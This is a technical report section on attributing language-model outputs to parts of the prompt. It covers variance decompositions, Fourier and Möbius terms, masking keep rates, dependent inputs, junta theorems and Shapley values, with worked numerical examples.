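### Words, sentences or documents

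An interaction between two words disappears from the analysis if both words belong to the same unit. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the pair "never" and "fails" accounted for 58% of the variance when each word was a unit. If that sentence were part of a long review and each sentence were a unit, the pair's interaction would be included in the sentence's main effect. Coarser units tend to make a model's behavior look more additive, even when the model is the same.

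Smaller units give more detail but require more model runs, and they can be hard to interpret, especially when a token is only a fragment of a word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score paragraphs or sentences first, then split only the highest-scoring ones into phrases and words. This saves a lot of computation on long documents, but it depends on the initial scores being right. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, so the method splits neither of them.

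Users can also exclude some parts of the input from scoring, such as punctuation or a fixed template. Those parts then stay in place in every run. If one of them interacts with a scored part, the method attributes the whole effect of the interaction to the scored part.

### How often should each part be missing?

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many of these disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including what it means for a part of the input to be absent. In this report, that choice is the reference distribution, the rule for which parts to replace, how often, and with what.

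The "how often" alone can reverse a conclusion. Take a function that equals 1 if all *n* parts of a prompt are present and 0 otherwise, and keep each part independently with probability *p*. The mean is then pⁿ. Since the output is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its variance is

Var(f) = pⁿ − p²ⁿ = pⁿ(1 − pⁿ).

If part *i* is present, the output is 1 whenever the other n − 1 parts are present too, which has probability pⁿ⁻¹. If part *i* is missing, the output is 0. With x_i equal to 1 or 0 for present or missing, the main effect is therefore

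f_i = pⁿ⁻¹x_i − pⁿ = pⁿ⁻¹(x_i − p).

The variance of x_i is p(1 − p), so each main effect has a variance of p²ⁿ⁻¹(1 − p). Adding up *n* of them and dividing by the total variance gives the share of all the main effects together:

n·pⁿ⁻¹·(1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ).

For ten parts, the results are:

| Chance of keeping each part | Runs with all ten parts | Share of main effects | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
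| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 5.0 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 59% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 96% | 1.05 |

The function is the same in every row, but an investigator would report that the parts have almost no effect on their own with fair coins, and that their separate effects explain most of the variation at 0.9.

The formula's numerator is the probability that exactly one part is missing, and its denominator is the probability that at least one is. The share of the main effects is therefore the fraction of incomplete prompts that lack only one part. Similarly, the share of the interaction among any set of parts is the probability that exactly that set is missing, given that something is. Main effects describe single deletions, so their share is large when most incomplete prompts lack only one part.

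A keep rate therefore also means little without the number of parts. For a condition with 100 parts, main effects account for 0.03% of the variance at a keep rate of 0.9, because a typical run is missing about ten parts. At a keep rate of 0.99, a run is missing one part on average, and main effects account for 58%.

Raising the keep rate can increase or decrease the share of variance that comes from main effects. When a prompt has two parts and both must be present, raising the keep rate from 0.5 to 0.9 increases that share from 67% to 95%. When either part is enough, the same change reduces the share from 67% to 18%. In this second case, at a keep rate of 0.9, the output changes only in the 1% of runs where both parts are missing, so most of the variance comes from their interaction.

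The right keep rate depends on the purpose of the attribution. Someone who plans to delete a sentence or two should use a high rate, so that the masked prompts resemble the planned edits. Someone who wants to know whether a short excerpt would be enough needs a low rate, so that most of the text is missing. One method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues limits how many units can be missing at once, which keeps the masked prompts close to the original.

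An attribution also depends on what replaces the removed input. Deleting "black" from "The dog is black" tests whether the model's behavior depends on a color being stated, while changing it to "white" tests whether the behavior depends on that particular color. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares three general rules for replacing missing inputs. An investigator can use one fixed baseline, draw replacements from data without regard to the remaining inputs, or draw them from data in a way that fits the remaining inputs. The three rules can give different main effects and interactions for the same model.

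### One term or 1,023

People often say that a model's output depends on "only a few" effects. They also need to specify the terms in which they write the function, because the number of effects depends on that choice.

With fair coins, the ten-part condition has 1,023 non-constant Fourier terms, all of equal size. But it is also simply the product x₁x₂…x₁₀, a single term that equals 1 when all ten parts are present. Writing a function as a weighted sum of such "all present" terms is called the Möbius transform. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the weight of a set S as

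a(S) = the sum over all sets T inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are present, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of parts in the two sets. For two parts, the weight is the output with both, minus the output with A only, minus the output with B only, plus the output with neither. The simplified formula for the film review had this form.

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) gives this mismatch as a reason to avoid the Fourier transform for functions built from such conditions, since a condition on *d* parts needs all 2^d Fourier coefficients. For other functions, the Fourier transform needs fewer terms. A function that equals 1 when an odd number of the ten parts are present has one non-constant Fourier term but needs all 1,023 non-constant Möbius terms, with weights as large as 512 in absolute value. If any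 one of ten parts is enough to produce the output, both transforms need 1,023 non-constant terms.

Möbius weights depend only on what replaces the missing parts, not on the keep rate, because they build the output up from a prompt in which everything is missing. Fourier terms change with the keep rate. When the keep rate p is not 0.5, the signs +1 and −1 are replaced by (x_i − p)/√(p(1 − p)), where x_i is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions* (2025) uses this version. At a keep rate of 0.9, a part that is present counts as +1/3 and a missing one as −3.

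But Möbius terms are correlated with each other, so their squared weights don't add up to the variance and can't be treated as shares of it. Kang and colleagues also warn that these terms are sensitive to noise. The weight for a set of ten parts adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of typical size *e*, the weight has an error of 32*e*. A Fourier coefficient averages the same 1,024 outputs, each with a plus or minus sign, so its error is *e*/32. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate a Fourier formula and then convert it into "all present" terms. This lets them report a short list of conditions without measuring each one directly.

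A count of terms is therefore evidence about a model only when the kind of term is specified. For the same function, one interaction of one kind can explain an output that would take a thousand interactions of another kind to explain.

### When words depend on each other

The variance decomposition requires the parts of a prompt to vary independently, but words in real text don't. "York" often follows "New", and a review that contains "boring" is more likely to contain "dull". If an investigator lets the parts vary as they do in ordinary text, the decomposition's terms become correlated.

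In a small example, two words A and B appear together in 40% of a set of texts, A alone in 10%, B alone in 10%, and neither in 40%. The output is A + B, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so it has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.8. Texts that contain A have an average output of 1.8, because most of them also contain B. A's main effect is therefore +0.8 when it is present and −0.8 when it is absent, which gives it a first-order index of 0.8. B has the same index, so the two add up to 1.6, although shares of a whole can't exceed 1. The formula for the pair term also gives −0.6 when both words are present and +0.6 when neither is, so it produces an interaction in a function that only adds. Fumagalli and colleagues obtain the same kind of false interaction for a weighted sum of two correlated, normally distributed inputs.

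The simplest remedy is to mask each part independently, as in the coin flips above, regardless of how the words occur together in ordinary text. But the model then has to process text that nobody would write. A fair coin typically removes half of the words in a sentence, and a fragment such as "Her never to" may lead the model to treat the text as corrupted. Fumagalli and colleagues describe the general problem as extrapolation, because the results depend on the model's behavior for inputs that are rare or absent in its data. The attribution may accurately describe how the model handles fragments without being a good guide to how it handles sentences. Larger units and higher keep rates reduce this problem but don't remove it. Capping the number of missing parts also reduces it, but the masks are then no longer independent, since masking one part leaves less room for masking others.

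Another remedy is to replace missing words with plausible ones. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's own probabilities for this. To score a prompt token, they average the probability of the response over all the tokens that could stand in its place, weighting each by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt. The score is

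A = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with this token unknown) ].

Text that fits its surroundings is much closer to what the model normally processes. However, the exact average has one term for each token in the vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, and the method needs a model that outputs probabilities.

Resampling also gives a predictable word a score close to zero, however much the model relies on it, because it measures what a token adds to the information in the rest of the prompt. The original token is one of the possible replacements. If the rest of the prompt makes it 95% certain, the response's average probability over the replacements is at least 0.95 times its original probability, so the score can be at most log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. That limit applies even if changing the token would completely reverse the response. A deletion that lowers the probability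 of an answer from 0.8 to 0.2, by comparison, has a leave-one-out score of 1.39. Resampling also doesn't make the words independent, so it doesn't restore a variance decomposition with uncorrelated terms.

A third approach keeps the dependence and changes the decomposition. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, require each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller subsets of its inputs. The pair term for A and B must be uncorrelated with both main effects, but the main effects may be correlated with each other. For the sum A + B, this gives the sensible result of two main effects, each +0.5 or −0.5, and no interaction.

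The variance then includes the terms' covariances as well as their variances, and Chastaing and colleagues add each term's covariances to its index. In the example, each main effect has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is 0.15. Each word's index is (0.25 + 0.15)/0.8 = 0.5, and the two indices add up to 1. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, report the variance and covariance separately, as a structural contribution (0.25 here) and a correlative one (0.15).

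These indices add up to 1, but they can't be read as shares of the variation, because some can be negative. Suppose that the output is 0.2A − B, with the same two words. The index of A is then −10% and that of B is 110%, because A's small positive effect tends to occur together with B's large negative one and cancels part of it. Il Idrissi and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, the terms are all uncorrelated only if the inputs are independent, so a better choice of terms would not remove the covariances.

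The generalized decompositions also require conditions that text tends to violate. Chastaing and colleagues assume that, however we split the inputs into two groups, no combination of their values is much rarer than it would be if the groups were independent. English violates this assumption because "Hong" and "York" are both common words, but "Hong York" almost never occurs. Il Idrissi and colleagues relax the assumption but still exclude cases where some inputs completely determine others. They name estimation as the first obstacle to using their indices.

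Researchers have since found ways to compute the decomposition in special cases, although *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes the calculation as a difficult and open problem when the inputs are dependent. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit terms for continuous inputs whose joint density is bounded and never close to zero. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for inputs with a limited number of categories, and it works for any kind of dependence. Exact solutions are practical up to about 10,000 combinations of values, provided every combination can occur. That is enough for 13 parts that are each either present or missing, but a single position that could hold any token in the vocabulary would usually exceed that limit.

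When many combinations of input values never occur, the formula no longer gives a unique answer. The procedure in the categorical paper then tries main effects first and adds an interaction only if the terms already chosen can't express it. This preference for simple explanations is a convention, but it doesn't hide every interaction. For a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variation.

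In the extreme case, two inputs are always equal. The categorical paper points out that crediting either one gives identical predictions on all the data, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Prompts in which the same name always appears in two places have this problem, and natural text cannot show which occurrence the model uses. An investigator can find out by masking one and keeping the other, but the resulting prompt would not occur naturally.

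## When does a small part of the input account for the behavior, and when can none?

The claim that a few parts of the input explain a model's behavior has an exact meaning once the investigator has chosen the output score, the input parts and the reference distribution. A set S of at most *k* parts accounts for the behavior up to ε if its closed index is at least 1 − ε. Someone who knows which parts of S are present in a randomly masked prompt can then predict the output score with at most a fraction ε of its variance unexplained.

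Equivalently, the total index of the inputs outside S must be at most ε. *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) describes the total index of a set of inputs as the relative squared error of the best approximation that ignores them. This holds even when the inputs depend on each other.

In "Her acting never fails to impress", the pair of words with the highest closed index is "never" and "fails", at 61%. Adding "impress" raises the index to more than 99.9%. So with ε = 0.1, these three of the six words account for the behavior, but no two words do.

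### What happens when the other parts are replaced

Someone who names only the parts in S implies that the rest hardly matters. To test this, an investigator can keep S as it is, replace the other parts with a fresh random draw and see how far the output score moves. For given values of S, the scores before and after are two independent draws from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Averaging over the values of S gives

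E[(f(S, rest) − f(S, new rest))²] = 2 · E[Var(f | S)] = 2 · T · Var(f),

where T is the total index of everything outside S. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, uses this identity to estimate total indices from pairs of runs.

If T is 0.1, the typical (root-mean-square) change is √0.2, or about 45%, of the score's standard deviation, which is larger than you might expect from "90% explained". A yes/no output that is "yes" half of the time has a variance of 1/4. The squared difference is 1 when the answer changes and 0 otherwise, so the answer changes in 2 × 0.1 × 1/4 = 5% of cases.

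Engineers often fix each unimportant input at one value for every run instead. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, prove that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance, is then at least T whichever values the engineer picks, and averages 2T over random picks. The best predictor, which averages over the unimportant inputs, has an error of T, and fixing them adds another T on average. In their test function with eight inputs, the fourth has a total index of 0.010, and fixing it gives an average error of 2.0% of the variance. Fixing the four least important inputs as well raises the average error only to 2.2%. The theorem requires independent inputs.

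More than half of random picks have an error below 3T, but deleting all the other text, the replacement people usually have in mind, is an extreme pick. Suppose that part A adds 30 to the output score and each of 100 small parts adds 1. If a fair coin flip decides whether to keep each part, A accounts for 900/1,000 = 90% of the variance. A random mask keeps about 50 of the small parts, give or take 5, so together they rarely change the score by much. Yet deleting all of them from the complete prompt lowers the score by 100, while deleting A lowers it by only 30. An investigator who deleted the small parts in every run would make an error about a hundred times their total index.

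### What the single-part indices can settle

A prompt of 100 parts has about 17 trillion sets of ten, so nobody can compute the closed index of each. The first-order and total indices of the single parts, which are only 200 numbers, often settle the question anyway:

- S is enough if the total indices of the parts outside it add up to at most ε. Every term that involves an outside part counts at least once in that sum.
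- No set of *k* parts is enough if more than *k* parts each have a total index above ε. Any set of *k* parts leaves one of them out, and what it leaves out has a total index at least as large as that part's.
- No set of *k* parts is enough if the *k* largest total indices add up to less than 1 − ε, because the closed index of a set can't exceed the sum of its members' total indices.
- No set of *k* parts is enough if the first-order indices, leaving aside the *k* largest, add up to more than ε. The main effects of the outside parts are all missing from the explanation.

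In the film review, "fails", "never" and "impress" each have a total index of at least 0.39. Any explanation limited to two words therefore omits at least one of them and leaves at least 39% of the variance unexplained.

These conditions leave some cases open. Suppose ten outside parts affect the score only through their exclusive-or, and this interaction accounts for 1% of the variance. Each part has a total index of 0.01, so the indices sum to 0.10, but an explanation that omits all ten parts loses only 0.01 of the variance.

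The mean dimension limits how many parts can be individually important. It equals the sum of all the total indices, so fewer than (mean dimension)/τ parts can have a total index above a threshold τ. For a mean dimension of 2 and τ = 0.01, that is fewer than 200 parts, however many parts the prompt has. The mean dimension in language models has to be measured.

The limit doesn't cover the parts below τ, which may be numerous. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) computed both kinds of index for masked regions of images and for words in text. They conclude that an input with a low total index is unimportant for explaining the decision. This is right for one input at a time, but before dropping all the low-scoring inputs at once, an analyst has to check that the sum of their indices is also small.

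### Yes/no outputs

When the output can only be "yes" or "no", a low mean dimension has stronger consequences. In *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell and Tan (2012) define a part's influence as the probability that switching it changes the answer when each of the other parts is set by a fair coin flip. The sum over all parts, called the total influence, is the average number of parts that could each change the answer if switched alone. It equals 4 · Var(f) times the mean dimension. Since a yes/no output coded as 1 and 0 has a variance of at most 1/4, the total influence never exceeds the mean dimension.

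Friedgut's junta theorem shows that a function with total influence at most K can be approximated by a junta, which is a function of only a few of its inputs. In the version in *On the Proof of Friedgut's DNF Conjecture* (Filmus and Minzer, 2026), the junta uses a set of at most 2^O(K/ε) parts of the prompt and gives the wrong answer for at most a fraction ε of masked prompts, where O(K/ε) means at most some constant times K/ε. This limit on the size of the set doesn't depend on the length of the prompt.

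This can be converted into a closed index because a wrong yes/no answer has a squared error of 1. The rule's mean squared error is therefore at most ε, so the total index of the parts it ignores is at most ε/Var(f), which is 4ε if "yes" and "no" are equally common. The conversion matters a lot when the behavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in 1% of masked prompts, a rule that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time without using any of the input, but it explains none of the variance. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) avoids the conversion by stating the theorem for Fourier coefficients: nearly all the squared weight belongs to sets made up only of influential parts.

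The proof first bounds the terms that involve many parts. Because the mean dimension is an average, terms with more than (mean dimension)/ε parts make up at most a fraction ε of the variance. The proof then considers terms with fewer parts. Switching a part with little influence rarely changes the answer, and the variance of a rare event comes mostly from interactions among many parts. O'Donnell and Tan show that if an event has probability α under fair coins, its main effects have a combined variance of at most 2α² ln(1/α). For an event with a probability of 1%, this bound is about 9% of the event's variance. Similar bounds hold for other terms with few parts, so parts with little influence contribute almost nothing to them. The remaining terms involve only influential parts, and the total influence limits how many of those there can be.

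The argument fails for numerical scores, because a part of little importance can change a score by a small amount every time rather than by a large amount on rare occasions.

The guaranteed set can be very large. *Edge-isoperimetric inequalities and influences* gives a more explicit size of about K · e^(K/2ε), where K is the total influence, apart from a correction that vanishes as ε shrinks. If K = 2 and ε = 0.1, the set has about 44,000 parts, which is more than the number of sentences in most prompts. For a prompt with fewer parts than that, the theorem guarantees nothing, although a small set may still exist.

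A better proof could not remove the exponential growth. Suppose an input has 7,100 parts in 710 groups of ten, and the answer is "yes" if at least one group is complete. O'Donnell and Tan call functions of this kind "tribes". With fair coins, the answer is "yes" in about half of the runs, and the total influence is only about 6.9. But an explanation that names every part in half of the groups (3,550 parts) has a closed index of only 41%.

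### When parts are rarely masked

Friedgut's theorem also depends on the keep rate. Filmus and Minzer point out that it fails when one of the two states of each input is rare. Suppose an answer requires all of 100 sentences and the investigator keeps each with probability 0.99. About 37% of the runs then contain every sentence. All the sentences matter equally, so any ten explain 6% of the variance and any fifty explain 38%, even though the mean dimension is only 1.58.

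Friedgut conjectured that a monotone function with limited total influence can be approximated, up to a small error, by a list of short conditions, any one of which is enough for a "yes". A function is monotone if a change in one direction (such as removing a sentence) can never turn a "yes" into a "no". Liu and Meng (2026) proved the conjecture in *Bounded Relative Boundary Implies Narrow DNF Approximation*. Filmus and Minzer shortened the conditions to 2^O(K/ε) parts each, which is optimal up to the constant in the exponent. They also extended the result to functions that are not monotone, for which the conditions become an ordered list of if-then rules. ChatGPT 6 found the improved argument when they prompted it, and they rewrote it for human readers.

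For the 100 sentences, the list is "the answer fails if sentence 1 is missing, or if sentence 2 is missing", and so on. Each condition involves only one sentence, but together they cover all 100. A behavior can therefore have a simple description even when no small part of the input accounts for it.

### Exclusive-or, sums and majorities

Three functions of *n* parts, all with fair-coin masks, show how a short explanation can fail.

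An exclusive-or of *n* parts is 1 when an odd number of them are present. If each part is kept with probability 0.5, the only term apart from the mean involves all *n* parts, so every smaller set has a closed index of zero. Someone who knows the state of every part but one still has only a 50% chance of guessing the output, because the last part decides it. Each part has a total index of 1. At other keep rates, smaller sets can explain some of the variance. If each of ten parts is kept with probability 0.9, knowing nine of them explains 64% of it.

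In an equal sum, every part adds the same amount to the score, so each has an index of 1/*n* and any *k* parts explain *k*/*n*. Explaining 90% of a sum of 100 equal parts therefore requires naming 90 of them. The only problem is the length of that list. The parts don't interact, and a single score per part describes the function perfectly, so the check for interactions that MacLeod and colleagues suggest would not detect this problem.

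Sums with unequal weights can be much easier to explain, because the closed index of a set of inputs is its share of the total squared weights. If each weight is half the one before it, the two inputs with the largest weights have a closed index of about 94%.

A majority vote lies between the other two, with both main effects and interactions. Let each part vote +1 if present and −1 if masked, and let the output be the sign of the total, with *n* odd and large. To find the closed index of *k* votes, run the vote twice, keeping those *k* votes the same and drawing all the others afresh. The closed index equals the correlation between the two outputs, as follows from another of Sobol's formulas. The two totals share a fraction ρ = *k*/*n* of their votes, so they have a correlation of ρ. For large *n* they are approximately normally distributed, and a result known as Sheppard's formula gives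 the probability that they have opposite signs as arccos(ρ)/π. The outputs are +1 or −1, so their correlation is

1 − 2 · arccos(ρ)/π = (2/π) · arcsin(ρ).

For a tenth of the votes this is 0.064, or about 6%. The three functions compare as follows:

| Share of parts known | Exclusive-or | Equal sum | Large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 71% |
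| 99% | 0% | 99% | 91% |

Explaining 90% of the variance of a majority vote takes almost 99% of the votes, because the few left out can decide a close vote. Each of n votes has little influence, about √(2/(πn)), which is 2.5% for 1,001 votes. The main effects of all the votes together account for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance.

A tenth of the votes can still help predict the winner, even with a closed index of 6%. *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions* treats the same situation as an opinion poll and measures the share of correct predictions minus the share of wrong ones. For a random sample of a fraction ρ of the voters, this difference is (2/π) · arcsin(√ρ). With a tenth of the votes, it is 20 percentage points, so a forecaster who predicts that the sample's majority will win is right about 60% of the time.

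Majority votes are also close to the best case for behavior that depends a little on every part. If an investigator picks each part independently with probability ρ, a term that involves *m* parts falls entirely inside the selection with probability ρ^m. The average closed index is the sum of the terms' shares, each multiplied by its ρ^m. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves that if "yes" and "no" are equally common and every part has little influence, this average is at most slightly above (2/π) · arcsin(ρ). A random tenth of the parts therefore explains at most about 6% of any such behavior on average. A well-chosen tenth may explain much more, for instance if only those parts affect the outcome.

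These figures all concern predictions across many masked prompts. For a single prompt, a few parts of the input may still be enough to determine the output.

### Why few single deletions can matter much in a stable model

Liaw and colleagues approach the question from the complete prompt instead of from random masks. They give each part *i* a weight w_i that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), and implement the values in between by reducing the attention that the model pays to the part. The output score is then a smooth function of the weights, and a Taylor series can describe it near the complete prompt. The series has a linear coefficient for each part, quadratic coefficients for each pair (including each part paired with itself), and so on. Let ‖T_r‖ be the square root of the sum of all the squared coefficients of order *r*. The score is stable if, for every positive number B and every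 order *r*,

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B)/B^r,

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. The main theorem uses only B = 4, which means that the bound on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each order. The condition comes from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which uses it to predict how a trained model would change if some of its training examples were deleted.

For a stable score, Liaw and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out values to within ε · α(4) using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model calls. Their algorithm computes the linear coefficients exactly and estimates the higher-order ones from random directions. It then actually deletes, one at a time, the parts whose estimates are least certain. They also prove that, for long prompts, any method with the same kind of access to the model needs at least on the order of this many calls, even when the score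 is purely quadratic.

These results describe how the number of calls grows, but the constants in the proof are large. For an error of α(4)/64 and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 58,000 calls, each of which also has to compute derivatives. It therefore guarantees fewer calls than plain deletion only for prompts with more than about 58,000 parts. In practice, far fewer calls may be enough.

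Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The prompt contained 12 short passages, and the seventh described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated. The question was which color the coating turns, and the output score was the log-probability of the model's original answer. Deleting the seventh passage lowered the score the most. The team then kept that passage in place and estimated the coefficients for the other 11. The overall size of these coefficients fell with each of the first four orders.

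This fits the stability condition but is weak evidence for it. The team had set aside the one passage that clearly mattered, and a single prompt of 12 parts isn't enough to tell whether α stays constant as prompts grow. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that deleting all 12 passages directly might have been faster.

If the condition does hold, only a few single deletions can have a large effect. Deleting part *i* sets w_i to 1 and leaves the other weights at 0, so the resulting change Δ_i is the sum, over all orders, of the coefficients that involve part *i* alone. At each order *r*, these coefficients are some of the entries in T_r, so the sum of their squares over all parts is at most ‖T_r‖². By the triangle inequality,

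√(Δ₁² + … + Δ_n²) ≤ ‖T₁‖ + ‖T₂‖ + … ≤ α(4) · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = α(4)/3.

At most α(4)²/(9t²) parts can therefore have a deletion effect larger than *t*. If α(4) is 3, at most three deletions can each change the score by more than 0.5, however long the prompt is.

This limit does not apply when several parts are deleted together. Deleting *m* parts sets *m* weights to 1, which moves the weights a distance of √m from the complete prompt instead of 1. A term of order *r* can then be larger by a factor of m^(r/2). Suppose that each part of a prompt adds 1/√n to the score. The linear coefficients then have a combined size of 1 for every *n*, so the score is stable. With 10,000 parts, deleting one changes the score by 0.01, but deleting all of them changes it by 100. This is the equal sum again, in which any *k* parts explain only *k*/*n* of the variance.

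It also misses redundant parts. If two documents repeat the same fact, the score may fall by w₁ × w₂, which is also a stable function. Gunn's experiments on a very small language model trained on a list of names suggest that predictions are accurate for at least small numbers of deletions.

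## What do Shapley values say when inputs interact?

Leave-one-out gives a score of zero to each of two documents that repeat the same fact. The Shapley value avoids this by also testing each document when the other is missing. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply it to a prompt, an investigator starts with every part missing, restores the parts one at a time in a random order, and records how much the output score changes as each part returns. A part's Shapley value is the average change in score when it returns, over all possible orders.

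Let v(S) be the output score when only the parts in a set S are present. Of the n! possible orders of *n* parts, s!(n − s − 1)! restore a given set of *s* parts first and part *i* next. The Shapley value of part *i* is therefore

φ_i = the sum over all sets S without *i* of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with *i*) − v(S)].

With two redundant documents, whichever is restored first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the answer requires both documents, the second one restored raises the score by 1, and each again has a value of 1/2.

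Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four properties that they consider compelling for any division of credit:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the score with all parts and the score with none.
- Symmetry: two parts that make the same difference to every set of other parts get the same value.
- Dummy: a part that never makes a difference gets zero.
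- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two functions, each part's value is the sum of its values for those functions.

Shapley proved that only his rule has all four properties. Leave-one-out has symmetry, dummy and additivity but not efficiency, as the AND function showed. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out that the proof needs those three properties too, because other rules also qualify if any one of them is dropped.

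### Splitting each interaction equally

The Möbius transform writes the output score as a sum of "all present" terms, each of which counts only when every part in its set is present. If the parts are restored one at a time, a term worth *a* for a set of *m* parts is added when the last member of the set is restored. Each member is last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets a/m. By additivity, a part's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of all the terms that contain it.

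In the simplified formula for "Her acting never fails to impress", the Shapley values are −0.04 for "never", +0.06 for "fails", −0.01 for "to" and +0.43 for "impress", for a total of 0.44. Masking "fails" lowers the score by 1.06, while masking "impress" lowers it by only 0.81, even though "impress" has a much higher Shapley value. "Fails" has a low value because its large negative effect on its own nearly cancels its share of the positive interactions.

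These numbers compare the sentence with one in which every word is missing. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, study the version in which v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others vary at random. SHAP, a popular method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values of this kind. If the inputs are independent, the terms to be split are those of the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition. For three inputs, the first one's value is

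φ₁ = f₁ + (f₁₂ + f₁₃)/2 + f₁₂₃/3,

with each term evaluated at the input under study. For the film review with fair-coin masks, "never" now gets +0.12, "fails" +0.24 and "impress" +0.27. They add up to about 0.63, the amount by which the complete sentence exceeds the average masked version. The value of "fails" is thus four times as large as before, for the same model and sentence.

### Why the variance version lies between two Sobol' indices

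Owen applied the same rule to variance in 2014. The value of a set is now its closed index. With independent inputs, this is the sum of the shares of all terms inside the set, so the argument about the last member to arrive applies again. Each term's share of the variance goes in equal parts to its members:

Sh_i = the sum over all sets T that contain *i* of (share of T)/|T|.

Researchers call Sh_i the Shapley effect of input *i*. It counts the main effect fully and each interaction at a weight of 1/|T|, while the first-order index omits the interactions and the total index counts them fully. Since no share of variance is negative,

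first-order index ≤ Shapley effect ≤ total index.

An interaction involves at least two inputs, so its weight is at most 1/2. The Shapley effect therefore can't exceed the midpoint of the two indices, a tighter bound that *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) also gives. It equals the midpoint when all of the input's interactions are pairs.

In the film review, "fails" has the highest Shapley effect (37%) despite having almost no main effect, followed by "never" (35%) and "impress" (28%). *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* concludes that, with independent inputs, Shapley effects are worth computing only when the first-order and total indices are far apart. But a wide gap means that interactions matter, and Rabitti and Borgonovo note in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* that a single input's Shapley effect gives no information about them. They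 propose a separate index for interactions.

### Two functions with the same scores

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let

f = x₁ · x₂ and g = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

Both functions equal 1 at (1, 1) and average 0 over random inputs, so the two Shapley values for each function must sum to 1. For g, learning either input raises the expected output by 1/2, whatever the order. For f, learning the first input leaves the expected output at 0, because the other input is still random, and learning the second raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so its Shapley value for f is also 1/2.

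| | f = x₁ · x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output after flipping one input | −1 | 0 |
| Output after flipping both | 1 | −1 |
| First-order index of each input | 0 | 1/2 |
| Shapley effect of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total index of each input | 1 | 1/2 |

For g, each value can be read as a contribution that changes sign when its input is flipped. This correctly predicts an output of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 when one input is flipped and −1 when both are. For f, the same reading gives the wrong output in both cases. No reading of the values alone can predict the outputs of both functions, because f and g have the same values but different outputs. The Shapley effects don't distinguish the two functions either, but the first-order and total indices do.

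Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, give an example in which the problem has practical consequences. An invented admissions rule admits anyone for whom g + d − 2gd is above zero, where *g* is −1 for men and 1 for other applicants, and *d* is 1 for department 1 and −1 for the other department. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both inputs average zero, the woman's Shapley values for gender and department are both 0. Her gender has a main effect of +1, which is canceled by its half of the −2 interaction. An auditor who relied on the Shapley values would miss that her gender decided the outcome.

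### Giving interactions their own scores

One response is to score pairs and larger sets as well as single parts. Since a prompt has too many sets to list, the investigator picks a maximum size, and any interaction larger than that has to go somewhere. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, show that the natural extensions of Shapley's four properties no longer determine a unique answer. The existing indices differ in what they add or give up:

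- The Shapley interaction index averages each set's interaction over different selections of the other parts. It gives up efficiency, since the single-part values alone already add up to the total.
- The Shapley–Taylor index restores efficiency. It measures smaller sets only from the prompt in which everything is missing, and assigns all larger interactions to the sets of maximum size.
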